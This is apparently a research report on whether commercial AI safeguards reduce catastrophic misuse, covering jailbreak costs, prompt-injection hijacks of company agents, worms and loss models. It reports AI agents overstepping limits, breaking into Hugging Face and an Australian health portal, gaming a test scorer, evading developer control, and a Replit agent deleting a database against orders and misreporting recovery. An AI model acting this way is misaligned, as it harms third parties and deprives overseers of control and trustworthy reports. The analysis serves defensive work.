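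FAR.AI automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It then estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on more than three-quarters of the requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to do this in every field tested, and $24 was enough for cyber attacks. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, though a skilled attacker could probably do it for less.

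A vendor's filter adds more protection around Grok than around Fable, because Grok's own safeguards stop so little. But an attacker can avoid the filter by using Grok directly. The least protected capable model that a person can reach limits what any safeguard elsewhere can achieve, whether it is a vendor's or Anthropic's.

These measurements aren't directly comparable with those for commercial filters, which Waibl and colleagues tested on fixed sets of prompts. Such tests can't measure how long an expert would need to find a new attack. A vendor could measure this by paying skilled testers to attack its product for a few hundred hours, and publish the result.

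### What the models could do without safeguards

All this effort would matter little if the models couldn't help someone cause serious harm. Laboratories publish their judgements on this in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and placed the model at a level it calls CB-1. In the card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged that neither model had reached the next level, which concerns new weapons, though it was less sure than with earlier models.

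Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in July, as a CB-1 model too. OpenAI uses a different scale. Its system card for the two GPT-6.2 models, quoted in Zvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates both "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and "Critical" for cyber. OpenAI also noticed that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, and adjusted what they refuse.

The laboratories evaluate their own models, and an outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to commission independent assessments. There is also evidence that models help novices less than one would expect from their test scores. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of a 2025 trial in which models frequently gave wrong advice to novices doing real laboratory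 work. Those models are more than a year older than Mythos 5.1, so the finding may no longer hold, but it is a reason not to treat every successful jailbreak as a step towards a weapon.

Companies now build ordinary applications on models whose developers say they could help someone make a weapon if the safeguards failed. Whether a company's own filter would recognise a request for such help depends on what the filter's vendor designed it to look for.

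### Whether commercial filters cover weapons

Some filters can catch such a person's requests. Those that Waibl and colleagues tested caught most plain requests about weapons of mass destruction, but products that look only for jailbreaks or prompt injections may not. One vendor's categories suggest that weapons are not a standard enterprise concern. Gray Swan (2026), which sells AI security and tests models for frontier laboratories, launched a public set of benchmarks that lists chemical and biological risks separately from "Enterprise AI risks", a group that covers cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, bias and how people interact with AI. Other vendors may still include weapons in their enterprise categories.

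A filter can also block weapons requests without a category for them. A guardrail like Uber's, which can block any request outside an assistant's job, could stop a ride-booking assistant from answering a chemistry question. This takes little effort and is probably effective for narrow assistants, but it doesn't work for a general-purpose assistant, which has to answer questions on almost any subject.

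The hardest requests to filter are those that look like legitimate science. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. The company therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to a review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a user who triggers these filters drops to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic could block this much because most of its customers don't work in biology. A vendor that did the same would lose its drug company customers.

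*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes SecureBio's test for this problem, a set of 542 prompts written by experts with doctorates. The prompts fall into three groups: the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict; risky topics that verified researchers should be able to ask about; and biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio regularly runs the prompts on models from ten developers. A buyer would learn much more from the same test on a vendor's filter than from a detection rate for plainly harmful requests, because the test would show whether the filter can distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

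### The case for adding safety at every layer

In a March 2026 essay for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes argue that outside companies can make an important contribution to stopping AI misuse. They compare it with payment fraud. A card payment passes through the shop's terminal, a payment processor, the card network and the bank that issued the card. Although in one sense all fraud happens at the bank, which releases the money, it would be a mistake to put every fraud check there, because another company along the way may be able to catch the fraud more easily.

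A request to an AI application also passes through several companies' systems, including guardrails, routing software and monitoring tools, before and after it reaches the model. Mawby and Landes see each as a chance to catch misuse. They add that most AI use happens outside the laboratories, and that people who work with deployed systems learn about threats a laboratory may miss. The argument is stronger for agents, because their actions may pass through many services before they have an effect. Mawby has a stake in the conclusion because he is building an AI safety company, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

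Layered defences help when every attack has to pass through them. On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's first bounty programme, about 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with safety training alone. An input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5%.

Checks on card payments are harder to avoid than checks on requests for information. A thief can avoid a careful shop and use the stolen card at a careless one, but the payment still goes through the card network and the issuing bank. A person who wants to know how to make a toxin can avoid the careful company, its vendor and the AI lab by running an open-weight model at home. The comparison with card fraud works better when the attacker needs something that only one company has, such as access to its bank account through a hijacked agent.

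An attacker would find other layers harder to avoid. Someone who needs synthetic DNA for a biological weapon usually has to order it, whichever model gave them the instructions. The same Homeland Security News Wire page lists a report on new United States rules for such orders. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports RAND's warning that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop weapons. RAND recommends restricting access, screening the ingredients, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. Mawby and Landes are right that defence shouldn't depend on laboratories alone. For biological weapons, though, a check on DNA orders covers people who use any model, while a filter on a company's chatbot covers only that chatbot's users.

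Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for looking beyond the laboratory in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024). They dispute the common assumption that a model is safe or unsafe in itself. They write that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is like trying to build "a computer that can't be used for bad things". They think this assumption has led to heavy investment in testing models before release, attempts to restrict open models, and the search for a level of computing power at which a model becomes dangerous.

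The way laboratories now sell their models supports this view. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, one for the public and one for vetted partners. A question about a virus may be harmless from a vaccine researcher but dangerous from someone else, and the text alone may not reveal who is asking. A company that knows its users has information that the model lacks. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) similarly distinguishes "upstream" work on a model's general behaviour from "downstream" work on a system in its particular setting, the traditional engineering approach to safety.

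But if safety depends on the setting, someone has to control that setting. Nobody does when a person runs a model at home, so any remaining protection has to be in the model itself. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on one such measure, removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. It worked and left other abilities largely intact, but further training could undo it. Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes judgement. Cullen's position is the better one, because someone refused everywhere else is likely to turn to a privately run model.

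### When a company's own tool is the dangerous channel

The coverage estimate changes when a company's application offers a capability that people can't easily get elsewhere. One example is GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for biology and drug development. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

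OpenAI offers the model only to organisations it has approved, which must limit access to authorised users and have a qualified person review the results before using them in experiments or other important decisions. The customer therefore controls part of the protection. A dishonest employee, or an outsider with a stolen login, would have a tool that refuses fewer requests than the public version. If the company locked them out, they would have trouble finding an equivalent tool.

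Suppose that every attempt to misuse such a tool passes through the company's controls, that the controls catch half of them, and that 80% of the people they catch have no comparable alternative. The company would then prevent 40% of attempts. This applies only to misuse of that tool, but it is more than 80 times the figure in the first example, even though the assumed detection rate is much lower.

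The most useful controls on a biology tool would be checks on who is logged in, records of what they asked, and limits on which projects they can work on. These controls use information that only the company has, and some vendors sell them. Legitimate users discuss viruses and toxins all day, so a text filter like those used on chatbots would either flag their normal work or miss an attack that resembled it.

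OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra included an outside evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). A company that connected such a model to real laboratory robots would increase the risk further by giving its users equipment as well as advice. An open-weight model on a home computer can't replace that equipment, so a permission check before each experiment could stop someone who had already obtained the instructions elsewhere.

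Companies and universities can put the riskiest specialised biological models, which design proteins or genetic sequences, behind a login. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people get around such restrictions by modifying or building harmful biological tools themselves. If an agent can rebuild a tool from its published description, restricting access to the original will deter fewer people.

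An employee could also misuse security software. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to people and organisations it has vetted, but the model's capabilities also power Claude Security, which is available to all its enterprise customers. How much an employee could misuse Claude Security depends on how tightly it confines the model to defending the company's own systems, so the limits that Anthropic and the customer place on the tool's targets would matter more than a filter on what the employee types.

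## Can hijacked company agents cause harm on a catastrophic scale?

An attacker who wants a particular company's money or data has to get it from that company, and its AI agent may be the easiest way in. A vendor's product therefore has a better chance of preventing this kind of harm than of stopping someone who wants only information and can get it elsewhere. Whether the product reduces catastrophic risk depends on how large the damage from a hijacked agent can get.

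### From planted text to damage

A hijack begins when an agent reads planted text, such as a sentence in a customer complaint, and mistakes it for an order from the company. It then carries out the order with whatever permissions the company has given it. The attacker doesn't need a password because the agent is already logged in.

If the retailer's refund assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a complaint, ordinary software that caps refunds at $10,000 a day will limit the daily loss to that amount, however the instruction is worded. Without a cap, the loss depends on how much money the assistant can reach and how soon someone notices. Caps work well for payments but poorly for confidential data, since an agent that can read the whole customer database might leak it all at once.

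Human approval also limits the damage, because the attacker then has to deceive a person as well as a model. It works less well when the agent asks often, because people start clicking through warnings without reading them, a habit the German web magazine Dr. Web refers to as "permission fatigue" in *Miasma-Wurm*. Approval is more useful if the agent asks for it rarely and only for actions the company could not undo.

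These limits determine what an attacker can do at one company. To cause $1 billion in damage, the attacker needs either one very large target or many smaller ones. Many companies build agents on the same few platforms, so one flaw in a platform can expose every company that uses it, and an attack that copies itself can reach new victims without further work by the attacker.

### What attackers have done with hijacked agents

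Two flaws in Microsoft products show how widely a company can expose its customers without any known harm. Microsoft disclosed one of them in June 2025, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the official record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and describes an "AI command injection" that let an outsider obtain information over a network. The victim didn't have to click on anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

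The other flaw was in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-21520, says an outsider without a login could view sensitive information. Its severity score of 7.5 reflects only a loss of confidentiality, since the flaw didn't let attackers alter data or shut down the service. Two days after Microsoft published the record in January, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) noted no exploitation. CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack, which they would need to do to hit thousands of companies. The record classifies the flaw as command injection and doesn't mention prompt injection, so it doesn't establish that the attack worked through planted text.

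Microsoft runs both services, so a flaw in either one exposes every customer, but Microsoft can also fix it for all of them at once. It fixed the 2025 flaw without customers having to do anything. Software that companies install themselves takes longer to fix because each company has to apply the update.

A case from February 2026 went further. Cline, which makes a coding agent, had set up an AI model to sort the problem reports that anyone can file on its public project page. The model could run commands on the machine it ran on. In *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company acknowledges that this was equivalent to letting every user of the site run commands there. A researcher reported the weakness on January 1, but Cline did nothing until he made it public on February 9. It then removed the AI sorter within 30 minutes and tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong one.

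On February 17 someone used the remaining credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the attacker "reportedly" obtained the credential by hijacking the AI sorter, so that step is likely but unconfirmed. The release was available for about eight hours, and the security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to The Hacker News (2026). The release installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, without the user's consent. Cline says the release delivered no malicious code and had little effect on users.

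The headline *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) overstates the evidence, because the 4,000 figure counts downloads rather than computers. But the same credential would have let the attacker send harmful code to the same users. Cline has since decided that any future AI automation of this kind may only read material and may not run commands. The attack depended on running commands, so this restriction would block it even if a filter missed the planted text.

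Attackers have also stolen money. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that in early May 2026 someone took about $200,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, which Grok decoded and repeated in a public reply as a payment order to Bankrbot, a separate trading agent. Bankrbot carried it out. Its developers had blocked orders from Grok's replies but left this protection out of the latest version. They say 80% of the money was returned.

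Later that month Bankr, the platform behind the trading agent, confirmed losses from 14 wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* puts the losses at $170,000 or more and says Bankr promised full compensation. The article seems to mix up details of this theft and the earlier one, so its explanation of how the attacker got in is unreliable.

None of these cases came near the catastrophic threshold. The largest financial loss, the Grok theft, was about $200,000 before any of it was returned, or one five-thousandth of $1 billion. Known cases may understate the harm so far, because companies can fail to notice or disclose data theft. They are also weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do, because whoever took over Cline's release installed a harmless program.

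### One flaw at 2,000 companies

Suppose 2,000 companies use agents with the same flaw, and an attacker exploits it at a cost of $500,000 to each. The total is $1 billion. If 30% of the companies use a security product that stops 90% of the attacks, the product prevents 27% of the damage, and the total falls to $730 million. In general:

total loss = N × L × (1 − u × d)

Here N is the number of companies, L is the loss at each, u is the share that use the product, and d is the share of attacks it stops. All the figures are invented, but $500,000 is not an extreme loss. Krantz and Jonker cite an average cost of $10.22 million for a US data breach, and at that cost 98 companies would be enough to reach $1 billion. The table shows the effect of changing one or more of the assumptions.

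| Situation | Total loss |
|---|---|
| No protection | $1 billion |
| 30% use a product that stops 90% of attacks | $730 million |
| 30% use a perfect product | $700 million |
| 80% use a product that stops 90% of attacks | $280 million |
| No product, but the platform's owner fixes the flaw after 600 companies lose money | $300 million |
| No product, but permission limits hold each loss to $50,000 | $100 million |

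Wider use of the product would help far more than a better detection rate. Strict permissions would help even more in this example, but that assumes they reduce each loss tenfold, which would be unrealistic where the agent's job requires broad access.

The $730 million figure is an average that might never occur. An attacker exploiting one flaw would probably send much the same text to every company, so a filter that missed it once would tend to miss it everywhere. In the extreme case, the product has a 90% chance of protecting all its users, leaving a loss of $700 million, and a 10% chance of protecting none, leaving the full $1 billion. A careful attacker could make the larger loss more likely by buying the product and revising the attack until it gets through.

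Detection can also protect companies that don't use the product. If the attacker hits 100 companies a day, reaching all 2,000 takes 20 days. A vendor that spots the attack at one customer on the fifth day could warn the platform's owner, and if the owner fixed the platform at the end of the sixth day, 600 companies would have been hit. To protect other companies this way, the product needs to catch the attack only once, but someone then has to recognise what it caught and tell the owner. If the product silently blocks the message, nobody else gets a warning.

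The best argument for counting a vendor's product as protection against catastrophe is that a vendor with thousands of customers can see a pattern that no single company could. Whether the public benefits depends on how quickly the vendor shares what it finds, including with competitors and people who aren't its customers.

### Attacks that spread by themselves

NotPetya shows that a software attack can cost more than $1 billion. In June 2017, attackers released this malware through an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program. The US and UK governments identified the attackers as Russian military hackers. The malware used stolen passwords and flaws in Windows to copy itself across company networks, and it made the data on infected computers unrecoverable. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion worldwide, and the drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion.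 Some of this damage was lost business, which might not count as lost or damaged property under California's law.

NotPetya involved no AI, so it is evidence of how much damage software attacks can do, not of how easily someone could hijack agents. It reached victims through a shared supplier, spread automatically and destroyed what it infected. The Cline attack also used a shared supplier, but the unauthorised release neither spread nor destroyed anything.

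Two worms in 2026 came closer to catastrophic scale. One of them, Mini Shai-Hulud, compromised more than 170 software packages, according to a review by the software security group OWASP that is summarised in SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. Those packages had over 518 million downloads, though presumably far fewer copies were infected. OpenAI confirmed that the worm compromised two employees' devices and stole a limited amount of credential material.

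Its successor, Miasma, reached 73 of Microsoft's code repositories in June. It spread with stolen credentials and hid in settings files that several AI coding assistants run automatically when a developer opens a project. According to Dr. Web, it used prompt injection against one assistant, Cursor. Miasma was therefore mostly an ordinary worm that used coding agents to start running. A prompt filter would have had little to inspect in most of these attacks, but a runtime monitor might have detected a coding tool collecting passwords.

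Some conventional checks also failed. ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks* cites the software company Cloudsmith, which found that some malicious releases carried valid proof of origin and looked to scanners like routine updates. Dr. Web reports that GitHub disabled the affected repositories in an automated sweep lasting 105 seconds. Microsoft notified a "small number" of customers who might have downloaded the affected tools. Neither ITPro nor SC Media gives a total cost for the worms, but the consequences they describe are mainly stolen credentials and disrupted development.

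A text-only attack can also spread between agents, at least in a laboratory. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a 63% success rate on a closed network. Isolating the agents from the rest of the computer stopped the attack completely, but none of the real deployments the paper examined had the critical controls switched on.

Partial protection can be enough to stop a self-spreading attack. Suppose each infected company infects 1.2 others on average, so the attack keeps growing. The product in the earlier example would lower that number by 27%, to 0.88, if its users were a random sample of companies. An outbreak that starts at one company would then die out after reaching about eight on average.

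With R at 3, the product only slows the attack. An attack that starts at one company passes 2,000 victims after seven rounds without the product and after nine with it, assuming no company is hit twice. Two extra rounds could be valuable if each takes a week, but almost worthless if each takes a minute. Nobody has measured R for hijacked business agents in normal use, so vendors can't yet show which of these situations their customers face.

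### When the security product is the shared flaw

Security software often has broad access to the systems it protects, and its maker can update thousands of customers at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage, which involved no attacker, cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion in direct losses.

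A faulty guardrail would usually do less damage, because a company can switch it off and its computers will still start. The company has to decide in advance whether the application stops when the guardrail fails, which cuts off customers, or carries on unprotected, which lets an attacker get past the guardrail by crashing it. A refund assistant can safely stop for an hour, but an agent that hospital staff depend on may not be able to. Monitoring software that runs on the company's computers with wide access is closer to CrowdStrike's product, and an error in it could do similar harm.

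Attackers can also use security software to reach its customers. LiteLLM makes an AI gateway, which passes a company's requests to different models and sits in much the same place as an AI firewall. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions of the gateway that contained code to steal passwords and access keys. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM said it believed the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software, but it was still investigating.

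LiteLLM says the poisoned versions were available for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for Britain's health service, gives a period of almost three hours. Even the shorter period could be enough to infect companies that install updates automatically. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were not affected because it specified the exact version of each component. Neither account gives a figure for the losses, and the incident is better evidence of how an attack can spread through security tools than of how much damage it can do.

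In the example of 2,000 companies, the product has 600 users and saves them $270 million when the attack happens. If an attacker took over the product and caused the same $500,000 loss at each user, the damage would be $300 million. The product would then reduce expected losses only if a takeover were less than 90% as likely as the attack the product guards against. A good vendor should easily meet that condition, but one with poor security might not.

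The danger grows with a product's market share. If 90% of the companies used the same product, an attacker who took it over could cause $900 million in losses in one incident. Competition between vendors limits this damage if they don't all depend on the same scanner, cloud service or model. Buyers could also ask a vendor to release updates to a few customers first and limit what the product can access.

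### Agents in critical infrastructure

An attack on a power station, water plant or hospital could also meet California's threshold for catastrophe if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. Attackers with an operator's access have already caused physical effects by conventional means. In December 2015, they took over control systems at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. An agent with the same access would give a hijacker similar powers.

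The hijacking cases above involved office assistants, coding tools and cryptocurrency wallets, none of which controlled physical equipment. There is also little public evidence about guardrails on industrial agents. Waibl and colleagues left agents out of their comparison of filters, so even its best detection rates don't show whether a product would recognise a dangerous command to a pump.

A text filter is poorly suited to that job because a command like "Open valve 12" may be routine or dangerous depending on the pressure in the pipe. Engineers already use interlocks, devices that keep equipment within its safe range whoever gives the command. An interlock that the agent cannot change would stop a hijacked agent just as it would stop a careless operator. In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and agencies in several other countries similarly advised operators to keep people involved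 in decisions and to plan for AI systems failing.

A hijacked office agent could still disrupt physical services. In 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution. An attacker might also hijack a coding assistant, steal credentials and use them to enter more important systems. Commercial guardrails and monitors could interrupt that attack early, although separate logins and networks would offer protection even if those products missed it.

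Financial services are also critical infrastructure, and a bank could suffer an enormous loss without any physical harm. In *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026), Mick McNeil, who runs the agent company Deliverance AI, says, "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection." The admission is credible because he sells to banks. A bank that lets an agent move money therefore needs transfer limits, delays on large payments and a way to reverse them, all outside the agent's control.

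## Do the same products catch agents that break limits with no attacker?

A bank's limit on transfers works the same way whether a criminal has hijacked the bank's agent or the agent is misaligned and moves money without being asked. A filter that searches for hidden instructions helps only against the hijacker, because a misaligned agent may have received only legitimate requests. Vendors often sell both protections in one package, so a buyer has to judge each one separately.

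### Which functions depend on an attacker

A rule in the payment software that refuses unapproved refunds would have stopped the retailer's agent from getting around staff approval, as long as the agent couldn't change the rule. The table sorts the main functions vendors sell by whether they work only when there is an attacker.

| Function | Needs an attacker? | What transfers to a misaligned agent | What doesn't |
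|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for jailbreaks and prompt injections | Yes | Perhaps catching misleading messages from other agents | Any protection when the request is honest |
| Filter for dangerous subjects | No, but it needs dangerous text | Blocking text on a forbidden subject | Telling permitted work on that subject from the same work done out of bounds |
| Separate identity for each agent | No | Tracing an action to one agent and cancelling its access | Control over an agent that gets hold of another login |
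| Minimal permissions | No | A ceiling on the damage | Protection where the job needs broad access or the software enforcing the limits has flaws |
| Limits on network access | No | Keeping the agent away from outside systems | Protection on any connection the job requires |
| Action log | No | Finding out what the agent did | Preventing it, or trusting a record the agent can alter |
| Review of actions before they run | No | Blocking a risky action whatever its cause | Catching actions that look routine |
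| Stop switch | No | Ending the run | Any benefit until someone uses it |

A filter for dangerous subjects classifies text by what it is about. If a company uses an agent to test its own network for weaknesses, the filter will flag that permitted work as readily as an attack on another company. The company would have to switch the filter off for that agent and lose its protection.

The functions that transfer best come mostly from ordinary IT security, where companies use them against careless or dishonest staff. They work only if the user or agent they restrict can't break the software that enforces the rules. That's a fair assumption for a refund assistant, but not for a model that is very good at hacking.

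Reviewing actions has an advantage when a breach takes many steps, because each step gives the reviewer another chance to catch the agent. With a filter, repetition helps the attacker, who can keep trying to get past it. If the results are independent, a reviewer that catches only 20% of improper steps would catch a breach of ten such steps about 89% of the time, but a single destructive command only 20% of the time. False alarms add up in the same way. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, a job of 200 harmless steps has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

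### Where the product would have to stand

The operator (whoever runs the agent) can see its task and actions and can shut it down. A platform that the agent uses, such as a code-hosting site, can see only the requests that reach it, but those come from many operators' agents. The organisation that the agent harms may not know that an agent is involved. Ordinary intrusion detection can still work there because it detects signs of a break-in, regardless of who or what is responsible.

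Buyers pay mainly to protect themselves, so the organisation at risk has a stronger reason to pay than the agent's operator. It also doesn't need the operator's cooperation. But it can't detect the agent until the agent reaches its systems, which leaves it less time to respond.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had hijacked the agents or told them to attack the company. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof.

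In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, with fewer safeguards than customers get. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

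The independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing tasks they couldn't solve.

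The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers (programs that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems) and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) says the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently related to the tests they were taking. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

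The agents' conduct fits two behaviours in California's definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The harm was far below the definition's thresholds. But in under 13 hours, the agents went from running a command on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so agents with the same access and a more destructive aim might have done far more damage.

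OpenAI already had several of the safeguards in the table. It limited the agents' internet access, but the limits failed. Many of the research jobs shared one login for an internal software service, so they lacked separate identities there. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. Its monitors read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had focused them on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research tests.

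The conventional alarms worked better than OpenAI's response to them. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop. After another alert on July 5, they took an internal service offline and repaired it, but the tests resumed on July 7. A stop switch would have helped after either alert only if someone had been willing to use it.

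Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises the missed warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds significant gaps in monitoring and governance. A buyer with a better detector but the same habits as OpenAI might have made the same mistake.

Hugging Face did detect the attack, but only after the agents had got in. Its detection system, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts, connected the signals that revealed the attack. Hugging Face published its account on July 16, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. It is less clear how much detection shortened the attack, because METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12 for reasons it couldn't establish.

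Guardrails also hindered the defence. When Hugging Face's staff sent the attackers' commands to commercial models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Still, guardrails can increase harm by slowing down people trying to stop an attack.

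OpenAI claims the safeguards it provides to customers would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround its Codex coding product could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. An automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before the model takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says the reasoning monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

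The automatic reviewer resembles what many vendors sell, so this is the most relevant evidence that such products could catch a misaligned agent. But OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards on an incident it already understood, and it gave no false-alarm rates. METR didn't check the claims. OpenAI also says its filters for customers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. The task was hacking, so flagging it doesn't show that the filters could distinguish the test from the attack on Hugging Face.

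### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

A month earlier, on June 18, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It tried to use a portal where researchers look up statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, and the agent found a way in.

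The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". Ordinary criminals have caused much more harm in Australia. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists a 2024 attack on the prescription service MediSecure that exposed data on about 12.9 million people.

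An injection filter would have found nothing in a request for spending figures. The portal enforced a permission limit at first, but its software was old and flawed. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the break-in when it happened. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past runs and had recorded it by August 12, but didn't tell the government until September 10. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company sent its warning to a publicly available email address.

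Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the site offline that evening, nearly three months after the break-in. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also suggested Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites. This advice suits OpenAI, whose agent broke in, but it's sound because a website's owner can't choose which agents visit it.

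OpenAI discovered the breach through its logs, though slowly and at great expense. The company told the inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents. Its review of past activity covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Few ordinary buyers could afford such a review, so they would need to detect incidents sooner or keep records that are easier to search.

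Live alarms appear to be much faster. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time and triggers an alarm if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much shorter than 12 weeks, but it is only one case, described by the company itself.

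### Replit's agent and a live database

A typical buyer is more likely to face something like the Replit incident of July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent on Replit's platform. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but he reported that it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that he couldn't recover the data, but he restored it with Replit's rollback function.

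Lemkin was both the operator and the person harmed, while Replit supplied the agent and the platform. He told the agent in conversation to change nothing, but no software enforced that order. No permission limit kept the agent away from live data. A backup did work as a safeguard, and it can work even when nobody understands why an agent went wrong.

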